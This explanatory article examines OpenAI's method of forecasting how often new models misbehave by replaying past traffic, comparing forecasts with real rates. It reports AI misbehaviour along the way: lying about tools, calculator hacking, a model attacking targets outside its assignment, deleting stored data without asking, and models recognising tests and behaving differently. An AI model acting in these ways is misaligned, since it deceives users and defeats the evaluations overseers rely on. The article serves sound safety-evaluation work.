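Here p is the forecast, and a lower score is better. At low rates, forecasting half the true rate adds a penalty of about 0.19 times the true rate. The penalty for this error is therefore 70 times as large for fabricated facts (322 per 100,000) as for extremism (4.6 per 100,000). The tests depend mostly on the common behaviours, although the researchers say they care more about large multiplicative errors than absolute ones.

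### Direction of change

A team deciding on a release may first want to know whether a failure will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues could compare the simulation with OpenAI's set of difficult prompts for nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 20 of the 27 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 16. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right 12 times and the difficult prompts seven times.

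Much of the gap between 12 and seven comes from extremism. Every model scored 0.0% on the difficult prompts in that category, which caused three of those prompts' six misses. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the difficult prompts in seven. The simulation's one mistake among the 13 cases was on sexual content in GPT-5.2, where the simulated rate fell from 56.2 to 37.8 per 100,000 while the real rate rose by two-thirds.

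Across all 20 behaviours, including those the difficult prompts don't cover, the simulation gave the right direction in 84% of the cases where the rate changed by at least 1.5.

### Assuming that nothing changes

The previous-rate baseline, which takes much less work, is the forecast that every behaviour will be as common in the new model as in the old one. The table compares the two methods for GPT-5.4, using the 20 rates that Williams and colleagues published.

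| | Simulation | Previous rate |
|---|---|---|
| Median multiplicative error | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Forecasts within a factor of two | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Largest multiplicative error | 21 | 5 |
| Correlation with real rates, on a logarithmic scale | 0.88 | 0.87 |

The researchers report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates across three releases. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because some of these behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that puts them in roughly the right order will have a high correlation.

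Their main registered test was whether the simulation had a better average score than the previous-rate baseline. If the two methods were equally good, each of the 20 differences in score would be as likely to favour one as the other. The test tries every combination of plus and minus signs on these differences, just over a million in all, and calculates the share with an average at least as favourable to the simulation as the real one. The share was 66% (p = 0.66), so the test did not show an overall advantage for the simulation.

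The result changed as the team revised its forecasts and corrected mistakes. The first figure in each cell is the number of behaviours on which the simulation scored better.

| Version | Against the previous rate | Against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 11 of 20, p = 0.64 | 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| April 20, after improvements | 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| After corrections | 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

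The rise from 0.20 to 0.66 comes entirely from correcting the copying error in GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts. That error had made the baseline look less accurate than it was. The researchers converted scores on difficult prompts into rates by fitting a line for each behaviour to the results of three earlier models. They later found a mistake in this calculation too, and corrected it after seeing the real rates, so they don't treat the p-value of 0.047 as confirmation.

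They emphasise the behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation forecast the new rate better than the previous rate did in eight of these 11 cases, and in only three of the other nine. Large changes matter most to a release decision, but selecting cases this way favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in every one of them. A team also can't know before release which behaviours belong in this group.

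Before release, the team could see only where the simulation disagreed with the old rates. For GPT-5.4, eight simulated rates differed from GPT-5.2's measured rates by at least 1.5, and five of those eight correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall. The best forecast was for how often the model lied about its tools. GPT-5.2's rate was 65 per 100,000, the forecast for GPT-5.4 was 198, and the real rate was 207. The previous-rate baseline would have missed this threefold rise. But the simulation also predicted that fabricated facts and calculator hacking would become much rarer, and both became more common.

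News coverage can give a more favourable impression. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the 92% success rate (12 of 13) but doesn't mention the previous-rate baseline.

### Unfaithful simulation and changed traffic

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, at 1.7 per 100,000 answers when the real rate was 35.2. Sampling error can't explain the gap, because 200,000 answers would produce about 70 flags at the real rate and only about three at the forecast rate.

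A forecast can be wrong because the simulation runs the model differently from the real product, or because people send the new model different messages. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and had it answer messages from its own conversations again. The model and the traffic matched real use, so any difference in the failure rate came from the test environment. They then compared this result with GPT-5.4's answers to GPT-5.2's old traffic. Both tests used the same model and environment, so any difference came from the traffic.

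The two errors can partly cancel. If the environment halves the measured rate and the old traffic raises it by a factor of 1.5, the forecast is 75% of the real rate. The total error is then a factor of 1.33, smaller than either error alone.

Most of the largest errors came from the environment. The researchers calculate that with a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They suspect the main cause was sampling answers through a different system from the one that serves ChatGPT, and they have since fixed this mismatch. New forecasts are needed to show how much the fix helps.

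When the environment's error is stable, a team can reduce it by also simulating the old model, whose real rate is known. The simulated harassment rate for GPT-5.2 was 37.6 per 100,000, but the real rate was 56.0, so the forecast of 36.5 for GPT-5.4 was probably too low as well. Multiplying the old real rate by the ratio of the two simulated rates gives 56.0 × 36.5 / 37.6, or about 54, which is much closer to GPT-5.4's real rate of 63.4. Across the nine kinds of disallowed content for GPT-5.4, this adjustment lowers the typical error only from about 1.5 to 1.4, because it makes some of the other forecasts worse.

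Traffic also changes while a model is in use. In the researchers' weekly data, the typical behaviour varied more during one model's time in use than from one model to the next. Changes OpenAI made to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain some of that variation. The GPT-5.2 conversations dated from December and January, so even the newest were nearly six weeks old when the GPT-5.4 measurement began on March 12. The researchers now think using only the most recent conversations would probably be better. They also warn that their results don't show how well the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do, such as the addition of a major new tool.

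### Models that recognise tests

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the measured failure rate is biased. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of answers when it takes a conversation to be real and in 0.1% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test 99% of the time, the measured rate will be

0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.1% = 0.109%

which is about a ninth of 1%. If it suspects a test only 5% of the time, the measured rate will be 0.955%. Running more tests doesn't correct this bias. It only produces a narrower interval around the wrong rate.

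Williams and colleagues checked how easily the simulation could be recognised as a test. They collected GPT-5.2's transcripts from real traffic, simulated traffic and six groups of traditional tests, then asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 whether each transcript came from real use or a test. Another monitor looked for reasoning about graders or oversight.

| Source of transcripts | Identified as a test | Reasoning about graders or oversight |
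|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Simulated traffic | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Traditional tests | 98.9% to 100% | 0.8% to 76% |

The traditional tests were easy to identify from cues such as exam-style questions. The 5.4% of real conversations that looked like tests mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Simulated traffic looked like a test about as often as real traffic did, so it should add little bias of this kind. OpenAI notes that many of its traditional tests also use prompts from real traffic and so don't have this problem.

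A model that can identify a test when asked won't necessarily notice one unprompted, or behave differently if it does. In 27% of runs in tests for scheming, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was undergoing an alignment evaluation. It did so in 0.018% of real conversations. A model could also suspect it is being tested without writing that down.

The bias can raise a measured rate as well as lower it, because a model may be careless if it thinks nothing real is at stake. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes simulated cybersecurity exercises in which the model attacked targets outside its assignment. The model often considered that the exercise might be a simulation, and the UK AI Security Institute couldn't tell how much this influenced its actions.

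Newer models may also be more likely to notice that a replay of real work is a test. In a simulation of employees' coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% for the original runs. OpenAI cautions that the 0.76% figure isn't directly comparable because the original runs came from several models. The outside evaluator Apollo Research found such awareness in 41% to 51% of its own test runs with GPT-6 Astra, depending on the reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it measured were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

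### Agents with tools

A chat model's reply depends mostly on the text of the conversation, but a coding agent's next step may depend on files, websites and the results of hundreds of earlier commands. Recreating all of these for a simulation is often impossible, and giving an unreleased model access to live systems instead could cause the harm that the simulation is meant to forecast.

Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 coding runs by OpenAI employees. To measure realism, they showed a judge model one real and one simulated ending of the same run and asked it to pick the real one. At first, the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the simulating model had access to the original run, the code as it was at the time, and a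 database of past tool responses, and could read from network services.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) had reported a similar figure, 47.5%, in April. Later models had lower figures, at 42% in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra. The judge also changed, so the lower figures may not mean that the simulation became less realistic.

The original run helps less when the new model takes a very different path from the old one, and new kinds of misbehaviour are likely to occur on such paths. The simulated tasks also came from OpenAI's own staff, so the rates don't directly apply to customers.

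### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't access ChatGPT's private traffic, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of its conversations with each of three models. The resulting forecasts had an average multiplicative error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. The WildChat forecasts were also right about which of two models would do better on a given behaviour 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

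In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and 19 behaviours. They found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. If the forecast is 10 per 100,000, the real rate could be about 1 or about 110. The forecasts are accurate enough to distinguish common failures from rare ones, but not to show that a rate is below a strict limit.

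The forecast errors were about 37 times as large for the six behaviours most closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools, as for the others, though a few extreme misses probably account for much of that. WildChat contains few agentic conversations. About two-thirds of the sample had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Even so, replaying WildChat revealed GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, at a rate similar to that in real use.

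Outside researchers also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which the grader uses to judge whether the model knew a statement was false. When Sheahan and Carroll hid this reasoning from the grader, the average error for dishonesty and similar misbehaviour rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies, using an OpenAI model as the judge. They acknowledge that the judge may have favoured other OpenAI models. The ranking hardly changed when they used a different judge, but that was also an OpenAI model. They had no private traffic from the other companies, so they couldn't check whether WildChat forecasts those companies' failure rates equally well. It may not, because the WildChat conversations all came from people using ChatGPT.

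### Failures too rare to replay

Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The check after release could also miss it, because a sample of 700,000 real conversations has only about a 7% chance of containing such a failure. The team would probably find no failures before or after release, and the forecast would appear accurate even if the product had 100 million conversations a day and the failure happened in about ten of them.

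The researchers suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily, then correcting for the oversampling. That could extend the method to rarer failures, but only if the old conversations can trigger them. If a new model can send payments and the old one couldn't, the old traffic will contain few requests that could lead to a wrong payment.

### Later forecasts and who checks them

OpenAI has continued to publish such forecasts. In April 2026 it estimated that about 56 per 100,000 of GPT-5.5's answers would break its harassment policy, but called the method experimental and sometimes significantly biased. It also suspected that removing personal details from the conversations had caused answers to be wrongly flagged for fabricated facts.

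By July, OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it couldn't fairly compare the April forecasts with GPT-5.5's real rates. The new harassment forecast, for GPT-5.6 Sol, was 8.6 per 100,000, down from 56. The simulation showed no significant change in harassment between the two models, so most of the drop probably came from the new way of measuring. OpenAI could have avoided the problem by keeping the April version and running it again on GPT-5.5's traffic after release. It says that being able to check its forecasts will be a priority for future system cards.

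The July card reports median errors of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. These come from having GPT-5.5 answer its own traffic again, so they measure only the error from the test environment. A real forecast also involves a new model and different traffic, so its error could be larger.

OpenAI did check one forecast in the July card. In the simulation of internal coding work, GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting stored data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its employees' real use. But some of the replayed runs came from an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast didn't rely only on the old model's traffic.

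OpenAI simulated 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and found 34 serious flags, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. That is a 53% reduction, with a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 70% if the flags are independent. OpenAI presents the result as a sign of how the two models compare inside the company, not as a direct measure of safety for customers.

In all this work, OpenAI trains the model, holds the traffic, supplies the grader and checks the forecasts. Using the same grader before and after release makes the two rates comparable, but it can hide the grader's mistakes. Suppose the grader catches every real failure but wrongly flags 10 harmless answers in 100,000. If there is one real failure per 100,000 answers in the simulation and four after release, the forecast will be 11 per 100,000 and the measured rate will be 14. The forecast will seem wrong by a factor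 of only 1.3, although real failures are four times as common after release as in the simulation.

An outside auditor could test for this by reading only the flagged answers, if OpenAI and its privacy rules allowed access to them. For example, GPT-5.4's extremism rate of 4.6 per 100,000 corresponds to about 32 flagged answers in the sample of 700,000. A few people could read those 32 answers in an afternoon.
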